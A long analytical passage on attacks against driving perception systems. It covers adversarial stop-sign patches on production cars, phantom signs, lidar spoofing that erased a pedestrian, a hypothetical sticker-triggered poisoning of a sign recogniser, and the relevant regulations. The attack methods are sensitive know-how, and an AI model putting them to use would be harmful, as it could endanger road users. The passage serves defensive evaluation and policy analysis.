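Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason why the attacks did so badly on real cars, and their calculation offers some support. On six public models, the three attacks hid the stop sign in an average of 39.1 per cent of images. Allowing for memory lowers this to 12.6 per cent, much closer to the 6.67 per cent measured on the cars.

Memory doesn't explain the differences between the cars so well. Car 1 did not retain the sign in any memory test, so it should have been the easiest to fool if memory protected the cars, but all six attacks on its stop sign failed. Car 2 did have the memory, and it was the only car that any attack fooled.

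Two details of the tests might explain car 1's result. The shortest gap in the memory test was 20 seconds, so car 1 could still have a memory of several seconds. The researchers also counted an attack as a failure if the car displayed the stop sign before passing it, and a brief display might have been enough. In either case, car 1 would have behaved in the attack tests much like a car with a long memory. Neither detail would explain why RP2 fooled car 2 in all three runs, when it transferred to other models less than a fifth of the time in its original paper.

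The models in the cars must therefore differ in important ways from the public ones and from one another. Wang and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer may have tuned its detector to avoid false alarms, which would make real signs easier to hide, or may still use an older design. They had no access to the software, so they could not check either idea. Stored maps are an unlikely cause, since no map would include a temporary sign on the roof of a car park.

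The calculation is also uncertain because it depends on how long the car must detect a sign before storing it. The tests established only that one second is enough. Suppose a sign is visible from 30 metres and an attack hides it with a probability of 0.9 each time the car has a chance to detect it. At 30 mph, the car covers that distance in 2.2 seconds. If storing takes one second, the car has about two chances and the attack succeeds 79 per cent of the time. If storing takes a twentieth of a second, the car has about 45 chances and the attack succeeds 1 per cent of the time. The published 12.6 per cent is an average over this range and over three speeds.

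### What three runs can rule out

All the attack runs took place on the empty roof of a car park, at 5 mph, on sunny afternoons. The low speed was necessary for safety, but it probably helped the cars resist the attacks. At 5 mph, a car takes 13.4 seconds to cover 30 metres. If storing takes one second, the attack in the last example succeeds 24 per cent of the time at this speed, compared with 79 per cent at 30 mph. A hiding attack that failed on the roof might therefore work on a road.

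Three runs are also very few. If an attack's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails in all three is (1 − p)³. The highest rate that is still compatible with three failures, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5 per cent:

(1 − p)³ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) = 1 − 0.37 = 0.63

An attack that works 63 per cent of the time would fail all three runs in one of every 20 such tests. For n runs without a success, the upper limit on the true success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 26 per cent for ten runs and 9.5 per cent for 30. By the same reasoning, car 2's three successes in three runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 37 per cent.

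The 28 failed combinations should not be pooled into 84 failed runs, which would lower the limit to 3.5 per cent. Pooling assumes that all the combinations have the same success rate, and they do not, since two others worked every time.

Wang and colleagues argue that more runs would probably not have changed the results, because the three runs always agreed. An attack that worked half of the time would give three identical results in only a quarter of tests, so 30 combinations without a single mixed result suggest that most of the true rates are close to 0 or 100 per cent. However, the runs agreed in only one place and one kind of light, which is little evidence of what would happen at dusk, in rain or at normal speeds. Testing already took over two hours per car, and Wang and colleagues estimate that 30 runs per combination would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change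 completely.

### Signs that do not exist

If memory makes it easier to trick a car into detecting a sign that isn't there, attacks that do this should work well on production cars. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested two cars from leading brands with printed patterns that resemble advertising or street art. They prepared the patterns on a public model and drove each car past them ten times per scenario, with the pattern either straight ahead or to one side, while a researcher in the back seat watched the displays. In 97 per cent of runs, the car displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning about children crossing, although neither sign was there.

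Ten runs per scenario make this stronger evidence than three would. If all ten succeed, the true success rate is at least 74 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The researchers also moved the car away after each run to clear its memory, so one success could not carry over into the next run.

The result fits the prediction about memory but does not confirm it. The speed limit pattern worked in 97.7 per cent of individual images in sunshine on the public model, so it hardly needed memory to succeed. The patterns, the signs and possibly the cars also differed from those in the hiding tests. Isolating the effect of memory would require hiding and inventing the same sign with the same car.

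Ma and colleagues withhold the brands as part of disclosing the weakness to the manufacturers, so outsiders cannot check whether a later update removed it. They recorded what the cars displayed, but not whether the cars braked. A car that adjusted its speed automatically could also compare the detected limit with the type of road, and a limit of 5 km/h on a motorway should fail that check.

An attacker can also project a sign or a person instead of printing one. *Ghost Attack* (2026), a paper on face recognition, describes experiments by Nassi and colleagues in which flat, short-lived images of pedestrians or road signs deceived driver-assistance cameras. Gupta and Passerone describe a similar attack with electronic displays that could make a car brake suddenly or drive too fast. Neither account includes a car model, success rate or manufacturer's response, so they show how the attack works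 but not how often it succeeds. The attack is still worth taking seriously because, in the memory tests, three cars stored a real sign that was visible for one second and kept it for a minute. They might also keep a projected sign in memory after it disappears.

### Lidar at driving speed

Earlier attempts to interfere with lidar on a moving vehicle were made at walking pace or slower. In February 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues presented tests at up to 60 km/h in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. They mounted a commercial lidar on the roof of a full-size car and drove it along a private road towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane. A roadside device directed laser light at the lidar to erase the pedestrian from its data. The researchers repeated the test with a newer kind of lidar, which checks whether the returning light pulses are its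 own.

The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian. The figures under attack are for 60 km/h.

| Distance to the pedestrian | Livox Horizon, no attack | Livox Horizon, attack | Hesai AT128, no attack | Hesai AT128, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
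| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |

The effect is clear at every distance for the first lidar. A car needs about 20 metres to stop from 60 km/h once the brakes are on, so a system that detected the pedestrian only at that distance would have no time left to react.

The attack on the second lidar had no measurable effect at about 20 metres. Sato and colleagues report that its success fell to 50 per cent at that distance, a drop they attribute to their device sometimes failing to pick up the lidar's signal. But the detector missed the pedestrian 51 per cent of the time there even without an attack. The only clean comparison is beyond 50 metres.

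No automated system controlled the car in these runs. To test attacks on a vehicle under automated control, Sato and colleagues used a PIXKIT, a vehicle sold as a platform for developing automated driving, with the open-source driving software Autoware. The vehicle stopped 7 metres before an inflatable car when there was no attack, but drove into it at 5 km/h under attack. In another test, false lidar data made the vehicle, travelling at 15 km/h, stop in front of a wall that did not exist.

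The collision was a failure of the whole driving function, which few attack studies demonstrate. But the vehicle detected obstacles by grouping nearby lidar points, without a learned model, so retraining a neural network would not have prevented the collision. The vehicle also relied on lidar alone, and a camera or radar might have detected the inflatable car. Neither vehicle ran a carmaker's own driving system, so carmakers had no findings about their own products to respond to. The later journal article *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025) also addresses how to detect such attacks.

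### Cameras and emergency lights

Some failures occur without an attacker. After 16 documented crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *PaniCar*, examined how flashing lights affect camera images. They used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to record a Honda Civic fitted with red and blue emergency lights. They also recorded such lights with the camera of a driver-assistance system from a second, unnamed manufacturer and with five simpler off-the-shelf systems.

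The researchers then ran four public detectors on the recordings. With the lights off, the detectors recognised the Civic in the Tesla's images with a confidence above 0.9. With the lights flashing, three of the detectors repeatedly fell below 0.4 confidence, low enough for many systems to ignore the car. The effect was strongest in the dark, and software that tracks objects from image to image did not remove it.

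This test covers only the production camera, because Tesla's own detector never processed the images. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that the real crashes may have had other causes. Their results show that the camera's images contain enough glare to confuse common detectors, so a manufacturer has good reason to run the same recordings through its own detector.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, replied that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had "not responded appropriately" to flashing emergency lights in certain circumstances. Tesla said that adversarial changes to the environment were outside the scope of its bug bounty programme, which rewards people for reporting security flaws. That exclusion applies to someone who uses lights to confuse cars, but not to an ambulance at the roadside, which is a matter of natural robustness and belongs in the operational design domain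 of any car that drives at night.

### How far a road test reaches

Tests on production cars show that an attack which fools most public models will not necessarily fool most cars, but also that production software does not always resist attack. Car 2 was more vulnerable to RP2 than the models on which RP2's inventors had tested it. A manufacturer therefore cannot estimate its risk from either the laboratory average or the 6.67 per cent, and has to test its own vehicle.

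The low rate of 6.67 per cent also applies only to attackers who prepare a pattern on a public model and use it unchanged. Someone who owned one of the cars could test many patterns and keep the ones that worked. None of the hiding tests measured this kind of adaptive attack, so the rate is not an upper limit for a determined attacker.

A successful attack on a sign display may not change how the car moves. If the car only informs its driver, the driver can still read the real sign or ignore a false one. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) criticises earlier studies of camera attacks for largely overlooking driver intervention and built-in functions such as emergency braking. Either might prevent a crash after a wrong detection, but a driver who relies on the display may react late. Measuring how drivers respond requires a closed-loop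 test with a person at the wheel, which is hard to do safely at 60 km/h.

A road test also applies only to the software installed that day, so testers have to repeat it after each update. Driving past signs, however often, cannot reveal a backdoor whose trigger the testers don't know or show whether a model leaks its training data. A few dozen runs cannot reveal a fault that occurs once in a million miles, and such a fault is likely to appear only in the records of cars that customers drive every day.

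## What records from deployed vehicles show

Everyday driving covers far more miles than any road test. But people keep records of it for their own purposes, such as patching software, repairing defects or comparing insurance risks, and each type of record leaves something out. Four types are useful for judging learned models in vehicles: vulnerability databases, reports of data leaks, recalls and investigations, and crash statistics.

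### What enters a vulnerability database

A vulnerability is a weakness in software that an attacker could exploit. Researchers and companies report vulnerabilities to public collections such as the US National Vulnerability Database, which lists each one with a short description and a severity score. An entry does not mean that anyone has exploited the weakness.

In September 2026, researchers at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology published a study of 413 automotive entries from January 2022 to September 2024. External applications, meaning phone apps, websites and cloud services, were the largest group, at 36.2 per cent (TRT Haber, *Arabanızın en büyük güvenlik zafiyeti beklenmedik bir yerde olabilir*). Software built into the vehicle came second, at 23.5 per cent (Centrum.cz, *Moderní auta mají nebezpečné slabiny. Hackeři mohou ovládnout vaše brzdy*). The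 share for external applications has nearly tripled since an earlier study covering 2010 to 2019 (Market Business News, *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services*).

The increase is probably real, since the share also rose when the researchers applied the older study's method to the new entries, but its size depends heavily on which entries one counts. Two of the researchers, Basu and Staron, had published a longer series the year before in *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities* (2025). They searched the database for automotive keywords and removed false matches by hand, such as an entry in which a web application could serve as "the vehicle for the attack", then assigned each flaw to one of eight parts of the vehicle's software and services. The table adds up their yearly counts.

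| Period | All flaws | In external applications | Share of all flaws | Share without chip flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2021 | 1,130 | 64 | 6% | 28% |
| 2022–September 2024 | 530 | 168 | 32% | 41% |

Flaws in chips and their embedded software made up 80 per cent of the first period's total but 22 per cent of the second's. External applications' share of all flaws grew more than fivefold between the periods, but it grew by less than half when chip flaws are excluded. Within the second period, external applications accounted for 30 to 32 per cent of all flaws each year, but their share excluding chip flaws fell from 53 per cent in 2022 to 33 per cent in 2024.

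The count of chip flaws fell from 334 in 2019 to one in the first nine months of 2024, but chips are unlikely to have improved that much. In *An AUTOSAR-Aligned Architectural Study of Vulnerabilities in Automotive SoC Software*, Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2025) point out that a keyword search can miss flaws because their descriptions contain no automotive keyword. The security company Trend Micro found that chips had the largest share of reported automotive flaws in the first half of 2023, whereas Basu and Staron counted only 22 chip flaws in all of that year.

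Other counts of where vulnerabilities occur differ just as much. VicOne, a Trend Micro subsidiary that sells automotive security, places over 77 per cent of automotive vulnerabilities in onboard systems. *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026) analyses flaws from hacking competitions and places 49.5 per cent of them outside the vehicle, mostly in cloud platforms. Competitions can reveal flaws that nobody would otherwise report, but the results depend on which vehicles are available and what the participants know how to attack.

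Many of the flaws are well known from websites. In an SQL injection, for example, an attacker enters database commands where a program expects ordinary text, and the program runs them. Basu and Staron counted 10 such flaws in the four years to 2021 and 77 in the period after.

None of their eight categories is for learned models. A database entry usually describes a fault in a particular product, which the supplier can patch, whereas an adversarial example exploits a weakness that many models share and that may have no patch. The databases therefore contain little evidence of how easy it is to fool a sign recogniser, but they include ways to reach the systems around it. For instance, a flaw in a cloud service might give an attacker access to training recordings.

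These records also provide little evidence of how often attackers succeed. TRT Haber reports that only 17 automotive flaws from the study period appear in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. That figure excludes any undetected exploitation.

### False data inside the vehicle

A flaw in a technical standard affects every product that follows the standard. Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) reports seven such flaws in CAN XL, the latest version of the network that connects a car's control units. CAN XL carries larger messages at higher speed than earlier versions, and the researchers expect it to become the main network for driver-assistance systems.

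An attacker who already controls one computer on the network could use the flaws to intercept and replace messages, take another computer offline, or send different information to different systems. The flaws do not themselves provide a way into the vehicle. The researchers confirmed them in commercial CAN XL hardware and demonstrated attacks on a test setup that imitates a vehicle network.

An attacker who can replace sensor messages does not need an adversarial example to mislead a learned model. If a radar unit reports a stationary lorry and the attacker substitutes data showing an empty road, even a perfectly robust model will interpret that data correctly, and the vehicle will keep driving. An attacker who sends different data to different computers could also undermine a design in which two computers check each other, because their disagreement would not show which one had received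 the true data.

The researchers propose changes to the standard that would prevent several of the attacks. They also recommend message authentication, which would stop a hijacked entertainment system from sending messages that appear to come from the radar. A hijacked radar unit, however, could still authenticate its own false readings. The researchers recommend intrusion detection as well, although several of the attacks were harder to detect than similar ones on classic CAN.

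CAN XL is not yet widely used in production vehicles, so the lack of recorded attacks on it is not evidence that it is secure. Its limited use also gives manufacturers time to correct the standard before it is built into cars that stay on the road for a decade or more. One company has already released a fix for its own device.

### The location of 800,000 Volkswagens

Driving data can leak without any attack on a model. In December 2024, it emerged that Cariad, the Volkswagen Group's software subsidiary, had left movement data from about 800,000 electric cars easily accessible to outsiders in Amazon's cloud, as heise online's *Stored in the cloud* reports. SiliconANGLE (2024) attributes the exposure to a misconfigured cloud environment. According to Techzine, a copy of one application's memory contained the keys to the storage. Lilli's *Oops* (2024) reports that the data remained exposed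 for several months.

Heise online reports that the storage held 9.5 terabytes of event data, including positions, and that the same fault gave access to more than 600,000 items of customer data, some with email addresses, home addresses and dates of birth. The positions were precise for 460,000 cars. The system recorded their coordinates to six decimal places, which several outlets give as a precision of 10 centimetres, but the satellite receiver in an ordinary car is usually less accurate than that. Even with an error of several metres, the positions would show which house a car was parked at.

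According to Techzine, *Der Spiegel* and IT experts used the data to find the cars of two German politicians, and more than 30 Hamburg police cars were also traceable. Cariad had tried to anonymise the data, but a few places and times are enough to single out most people, as the mobile-phone studies showed. An intruder could also have matched the cars to customer records.

Volkswagen told customers that they did not need to do anything, since the leak had not exposed passwords or payment data. This is a weak reassurance, because customers cannot change the record of where their car has been for the past year as they could change a password.

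Differential privacy during training would not have prevented this leak, because it limits what a trained model reveals, whereas the leaked keys gave access to the stored recordings themselves. Keeping fewer recordings, or keeping them in the cars, would have reduced the damage. In *Data leak affecting owners of Volkswagen Group electric vehicles*, a written question to the European Commission, Złotowski (2025) raised the same concern about one company amassing so much personal data. Any such store also poses a risk to integrity, because an intruder could poison the data if leaked keys allowed changing recordings as well as reading them.

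The public knows about this case because a whistleblower contacted *Der Spiegel* and because the Chaos Computer Club, a German association of security researchers, investigated. *Wir wissen, wo dein Auto steht*, by Flüpke and Kreil, presents the findings. Cariad says it responded within a day of the club's warning. A company that finds such a fault itself may fix it without publicity, and copying a file doesn't remove the original, so the copying can go unnoticed. The number of reported leaks is therefore a minimum. Membership inference is even less likely to be reported, since someone who runs that attack on a copy of a model leaves no trace at the company that trained it.

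### Floods, smoke and a hundred stopped taxis

In a recall, a manufacturer reports a safety defect to the regulator and repairs every affected vehicle, often through a software update. Regulators can also open their own investigations.

Two companies issued recalls in 2026 after their robotaxis failed in unusual surroundings. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled over a hundred vehicles in July because they failed to identify smoke. One of them had driven into an active emergency. A few months earlier, Waymo had issued a recall after several of its taxis drove into flooded streets.

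Nobody had altered the roads or the models, so these were failures of natural robustness. Even if a car's operational design domain excludes flooded streets, the car still has to recognise when it is about to enter one, which is much the same perception problem.

A short account of a recall rarely shows which part of the software failed. A car might drive into floodwater because its perception model classifies the smooth surface as road, because it detects the water but misjudges the depth, or because its planning software has no suitable response. Adding pictures of floods to the training data would help with the first problem but might not help with the planning software. The weather experiments described earlier would not have identified the cause either, since they mostly tested fog, rain, snow and darkness.

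Recalls also come late, because someone first has to notice a defect and link it to the software. The number of recalled vehicles does not measure how often a fault occurs. Every car with the same software has the same defect, so a fault that has appeared once can lead to the recall of a whole fleet.

A shared fault can also affect the whole fleet at once. In Wuhan, China, at least 100 robotaxis stopped in the middle of the road because of what Engadget calls a "system malfunction". This description does not identify which component failed, which could have been a server, a network connection or software in the cars. There is no basis for blaming a learned model.

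The stoppage is still relevant because reliability figures for single cars don't show this kind of risk. Suppose 1,000 taxis stall for an average of one hour each per year. If the stalls are independent, usually no more than one taxi in the city is stalled at any time. With the same average, if a shared fault stalls them all at once, 1,000 taxis block the streets for the same hour.

Driving systems commonly stop the car when they cannot continue, which is often the safest choice for a single car. But a hundred cars stopping together can block ambulances and other traffic. A backdoor in a model that every car runs could have the same effect if an attacker presented the trigger to many cars at once.

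### What a crash rate leaves out

Analysts calculate a crash rate by dividing the number of crashes by the distance driven, then compare it with the rate for human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, found that Waymo's robotaxis had roughly 65 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers last year, according to Engadget. Waymo claims 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries, based on its own statistics. These results apply only to Waymo, and Tesla's robotaxis had more crashes than human drivers when the service started in Austin, Texas.

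A large reduction in crashes is good evidence of safety in ordinary traffic, but crash rates omit harm that occurs without a collision. Engadget cites a *TechCrunch* investigation that found Waymo and Zoox vehicles injured dozens of test drivers last year. The drivers suffered sprains and whiplash, often because the car braked sharply for debris that did not exist. The Wuhan stoppage might not appear in crash statistics either.

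Nor does a crash rate measure resistance to an attacker. Let a be the share of miles on which someone attacks the car, c₀ the crash rate on ordinary miles and c₁ the crash rate under attack. The measured rate is

c = (1 − a)·c₀ + a·c₁

If nobody attacks, a is zero and the measured rate equals c₀, whatever the value of c₁. The fleet's record would therefore be the same whether its vehicles would resist every attack or crash every time.

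If the human crash rate is set at 1, a fleet with 65 per cent fewer crashes has a c₀ of 0.35. If attacks raised the crash rate on affected miles to 1,000 times the human rate, the fleet would lose its entire advantage once they affected 0.065 per cent of its miles, or about one mile in 1,500. The factor of 1,000 is hypothetical, and crash records cannot be used to determine the real one.

If a fleet drives 100 million miles without a certain kind of crash, the true rate is below about three per 100 million miles at 95 per cent confidence, provided that future driving resembles past driving. That may be a reasonable assumption for rain or worn road markings, but an attacker looks for situations the fleet has not met, however many miles it has driven. Every software update also weakens the assumption, because the recorded miles were driven with earlier versions.

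### Easier routes, or attacks that nobody recognises

It is hard to know how often anyone attacks a deep learning model on a public road. Neither Engadget's account of the recalls and the Wuhan stoppage nor heise online's account of the Volkswagen leak mentions an adversarial example or poisoned training data. Trend Micro wrote that the notable car-hacking demonstrations of 2023 took place under controlled conditions, with no known exploits outside them. A few prominent cases and one company's review of one year are too little evidence to show that no such attack has happened.

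If attacks on models are rare, the simplest explanation is that attackers have easier routes. Highways News' *Kaspersky uncovers vehicle telematics flaws that could let hackers take control* describes an audit in which the security company Kaspersky found an SQL injection flaw in a contractor's web application. From there, an attacker could have reached the manufacturer's telematics, the system that exchanges data with its cars, and might have been able to shift gears or switch off the engine while someone was driving. Kaspersky sells security services, and the article describes this control over the car only as potential. Still, an attacker with that kind of access would have little reason to spend months designing a sticker to fool a car's vision model.

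A security expert told Auto Express that most criminals want money and gain little from making cars crash. VicOne estimates that cyberattacks cost the automotive industry tens of billions of dollars from 2022 to 2024 through ransomware, data breaches and disrupted operations. The amount is a vendor's estimate, but criminals can profit from these attacks without fooling a vehicle's camera. The same expert considered hostile states a real concern, and a state might well want to cause disruption.

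Attacks may also happen without anyone recognising them. A sticker can disappear before an investigator arrives. The car may have kept no recording, since its software records only certain events. Nobody can read the reason for a wrong output from the model's parameters. Cars also already brake for objects that do not exist, and NHTSA spent four years investigating such braking in Teslas. If an attack made one car brake for no reason, the resulting complaint would resemble many others.

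Crashes can be hard to explain even when nobody is hiding anything. Researchers studying the crashes into parked emergency vehicles showed that flashing lights can confuse common detectors, but they could not confirm that this had caused the crashes.

How much an empty record proves depends on the chance q that investigators recognise an attack when one occurs. If there have been N attacks, the probability that the record contains none of them is

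(1 − q)ᴺ

If each attack had a 50 per cent chance of being recorded, five attacks would leave an empty record only about 3 per cent of the time, so an empty record would be strong evidence that attacks are very rare. If the chance were 1 per cent, even 298 attacks would leave an empty record 5 per cent of the time. Nobody has measured this chance for attacks on driving models, and it probably differs by motive. Extortionists have to announce what they have done to be paid, whereas a saboteur may prefer the failure to look like an accident.

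Easier routes are the better explanation for ordinary criminals, because both the flaws and the financial motives are documented. This explanation is much less convincing for a state or a saboteur, who may have reasons to attack a model and conceal the attack. The easier routes also give no lasting protection, because attacks on models become relatively more attractive if manufacturers secure their websites and cloud storage. Tests on commercial sign recognition have already shown that printed patterns can fool some production cars.

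Better records would help separate the two explanations. If an operator kept the raw sensor data and the exact software version from every unexplained stop, outside investigators could rerun the software on that data, then repeat the run with a suspicious poster or road marking masked out. If the car no longer stopped, they would know which object had caused the error. They would still have to find out whether someone had designed the object to cause it.

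## What laws and standards require

Countries differ in what a manufacturer must prove before it can sell a car, and in whether it must keep records of unexplained stops. In the European Union, Japan and many other places, the manufacturer needs type approval. An authority examines and approves a vehicle design, and the manufacturer may then sell every vehicle that matches it. Many of the technical rules come from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), and countries that apply a UN regulation recognise one another's approvals under it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

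### Cybersecurity and software updates

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) is in force and applies to almost every road vehicle with at least one electronic control unit, from motorcycles to lorries and trailers. The manufacturer must first show that it has a cybersecurity management system, meaning processes for finding and treating risks from development until the last vehicle of the type leaves the road. The certificate for this system is valid for at most three years.

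For each vehicle type, the manufacturer then submits a risk assessment, its protective measures and its test results. The authority checks these documents and tests a sample of the measures on a vehicle, concentrating on the risks that the manufacturer rated as high. The tests may therefore also miss a risk that the manufacturer overlooked.

The manufacturer must consider every threat in Annex 5, which gives 67 examples. None of them mentions training data, poisoning or adversarial examples. The word "backdoors" appears, but it refers to hidden ways into a server. The table shows the entries closest to attacks on learned models.

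| Attack | Closest entries in Annex 5 | Listed protection |
|---|---|---|
| An insider poisons the training data | Staff abuse their access to a server; someone manipulates software before an update | Controls against insiders; secure update procedures |
| A supplier delivers a model with a backdoor | Hardware or software engineered to enable an attack | Good practice in development |
| A sticker alters a road sign | Manipulation of the information a sensor collects; interference with sensors | Preventing unauthorised access; securing remote access |
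| A hijacked car sends false detections | Malicious V2X messages | Checking that messages are authentic and unchanged |

Some of the listed protections do not work against these attacks. Access controls may help against the annex's example of sensor manipulation, a magnet held against a gearbox sensor, but they cannot stop someone from putting a sticker on a sign, because that person never touches the car. False messages from a hijacked car also pass an authenticity check.

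Despite these gaps, the regulation requires the manufacturer to consider "any other relevant risk" and to find another protection where the listed one is insufficient. A manufacturer that knows of research on altered signs would find it hard to justify ignoring the risk. It might still argue that a sticker falls outside the regulation, which defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and the text does not settle whether a sticker is such a threat.

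The US taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev and colleagues (NIST AI 100-2) can help fill the gap. It is voluntary and sets no pass mark, but it describes evasion (the use of adversarial examples), poisoning and privacy attacks in detail. An authority could use it as a checklist and ask why a risk assessment leaves out any of these attacks.

Regulation 155 also requires vehicles to provide data for analysing attempted and successful attacks, and requires manufacturers to report on their monitoring at least once a year. This should make some attacks easier to recognise. But the regulation does not specify which data to keep, so a manufacturer might log network messages but no camera images. The log would then be little help in investigating a suspicious poster.

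UN Regulation 156, also in force, covers software updates. The manufacturer must protect updates against tampering, keep track of the software versions in its vehicles and assess whether an update affects anything the authority has approved. It again shows compliance through a certified management system and checks on the vehicle type. Annex 5 of Regulation 155 lists the threats to updates, so Regulation 156 has no threat list of its own.

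A retrained traffic-sign recogniser reaches the car as a software update, so these duties apply to it. But if the manufacturer unknowingly trained it on poisoned data, the update still passes every authenticity check.

### The safety case for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted rules for systems that drive without human supervision (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The vote did not bring them into force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft regulation, provisionally numbered 185. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of those countries object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

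The forum also adopted a parallel global technical regulation, which suits countries without type approval, such as the United States. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), it requires a safety management system, monitoring after the vehicles go on sale, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads. Both texts cover systems that perform the entire driving task, so a sign recogniser that only informs the driver, like those in the car-park tests, would not need approval under them.

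The main evidence is a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The manufacturer makes a claim, explains why it should be true and supports each step with evidence. For example, it might claim that its car will stop at a junction even if someone has altered the stop sign. The argument could be that the car also has a map showing the sign, and the evidence could be 500 test drives with altered signs.

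An assessor can then challenge the argument as well as check the test result. If the manufacturer builds its map from the same recogniser's detections, a poisoned model could remove the sign from both the detections and the map. The 500 drives would not reveal this if they all used an old map. The assessor should ask for evidence that the map and the recogniser are independent.

The argument has to meet a general standard. According to Connected Automated Driving, it must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) compares the required performance with that of a competent human driver. Neither description gives much guidance on attacks that fool a model but would never fool a person.

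More specific rules for learned models may come later. A UN working group is still drafting a reference document on AI in vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one of the group's agendas treats data as a "safety-relevant engineering artefact", which would put training sets under the same kind of control as brake components. The group responsible for the automated driving rules expects to deliver its final round of amendments by January 2029. Until then, much depends on how manufacturers and authorities interpret the safety case. Guidance on what evidence they should expect was also still in draft in spring 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

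### One poisoned sign recogniser, four standards

Manufacturers usually rely on international standards for the engineering work needed for approval. These standards are voluntary, and following one does not replace the authority's own assessment, as VicOne's *UN R155 compliance* points out. Each of the four main standards covers a different cause of harm.

Suppose a company that sells road images adds a small yellow sticker to 200 stop signs in its collection of 10 million images and labels those signs "speed limit". A car manufacturer trains its recogniser on the collection, tests it on clean images and sends it to its fleet in a signed update. Months later, a car misclassifies a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign and drives past without stopping.

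ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken chip or a programming error. It would help engineers detect a memory error that corrupts one of the recogniser's parameters. In the poisoned recogniser, however, every chip works and the program applies the parameters correctly. An engineer could classify the faulty parameters as a development error, but tests on clean images would not reveal it.

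ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, because the function cannot cope with a situation such as glare. Engineers look for such situations and test them, so they might find the trigger by chance when testing signs with graffiti or stickers. But the standard leaves deliberate attacks to cybersecurity engineering, and engineers looking for natural hazards have no particular reason to try a yellow sticker.

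ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts the two safety standards to AI in road vehicles. It also covers the data, including what a dataset should contain and how to check it. As a "publicly available specification" (PAS), it has a lower status than a full international standard, and ISO can publish it with less agreement among its members. It gives engineers the best reason to look at the 200 images, but a quality target meant for accidental errors could still let them through. If the developer accepts 0.1 per cent wrong labels, the collection may contain 10,000 of them, whereas the poisoned images make up only 0.002 per cent of the collection.

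ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks, and engineers following it list what needs protection, work out who might attack it and how, and estimate the damage. If they list the training images, they should ask what the supplier could do to those images. The standard dates from 2021 and was written for vehicle electronics in general, so a team can follow it closely and still list only control units, keys and network connections.

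| Standard | Cause of harm | Could catch the poisoning if | Likely to miss it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults | An independent component blocks the wrong manoeuvre | The component relies on the same recogniser |
| ISO 21448 | Limits of a working function | Engineers test the right kind of sticker | They test only natural conditions |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors and weaknesses of AI, including its data | A check finds the false labels | The check samples too few images |
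| ISO/SAE 21434 | Attacks | The risk assessment covers training data and its suppliers | It stops at the vehicle's electronics |

The teams that apply these standards can easily leave a problem that neither takes responsibility for. Safety engineers check the images for mistakes but assume that nobody tampered with them, while security engineers protect the server that stores the images but assume that they were correct on arrival. Each team can pass its own audit while the 200 images stay in the collection.

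Regulation 155 makes the manufacturer responsible for managing risks from suppliers, so a manufacturer applying for approval cannot blame the image company. Someone at the manufacturer has to be responsible for both the origin and the quality of the data. That person needs to learn from the safety engineers which wrong labels could cause a crash, and from the security engineers who could have changed them.

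### What the EU AI Act leaves to vehicle law

The EU AI Act names the attacks missing from Annex 5. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, the developer must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Article 10 adds requirements for data quality. The developer shows compliance through technical documentation and a conformity assessment, but the Act itself sets no numerical limit for robustness.

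Most of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to cars. A vehicle's AI system can be high-risk under the Act if it is a safety component and the vehicle needs third-party approval. But under Article 2(2), only a few articles apply to systems in products covered by the laws in Section B of Annex I, which include the law on vehicle type approval. Those few do not include Article 10, on data governance, or Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A sign recogniser that helps to control a car can therefore count as high-risk without having to meet the requirements for high-risk systems.

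The Act affects vehicles indirectly. When the European Commission adopts new technical rules under the vehicle laws, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A future approval rule could therefore cover poisoning and adversarial examples, though "take into account" gives the Commission a good deal of freedom.

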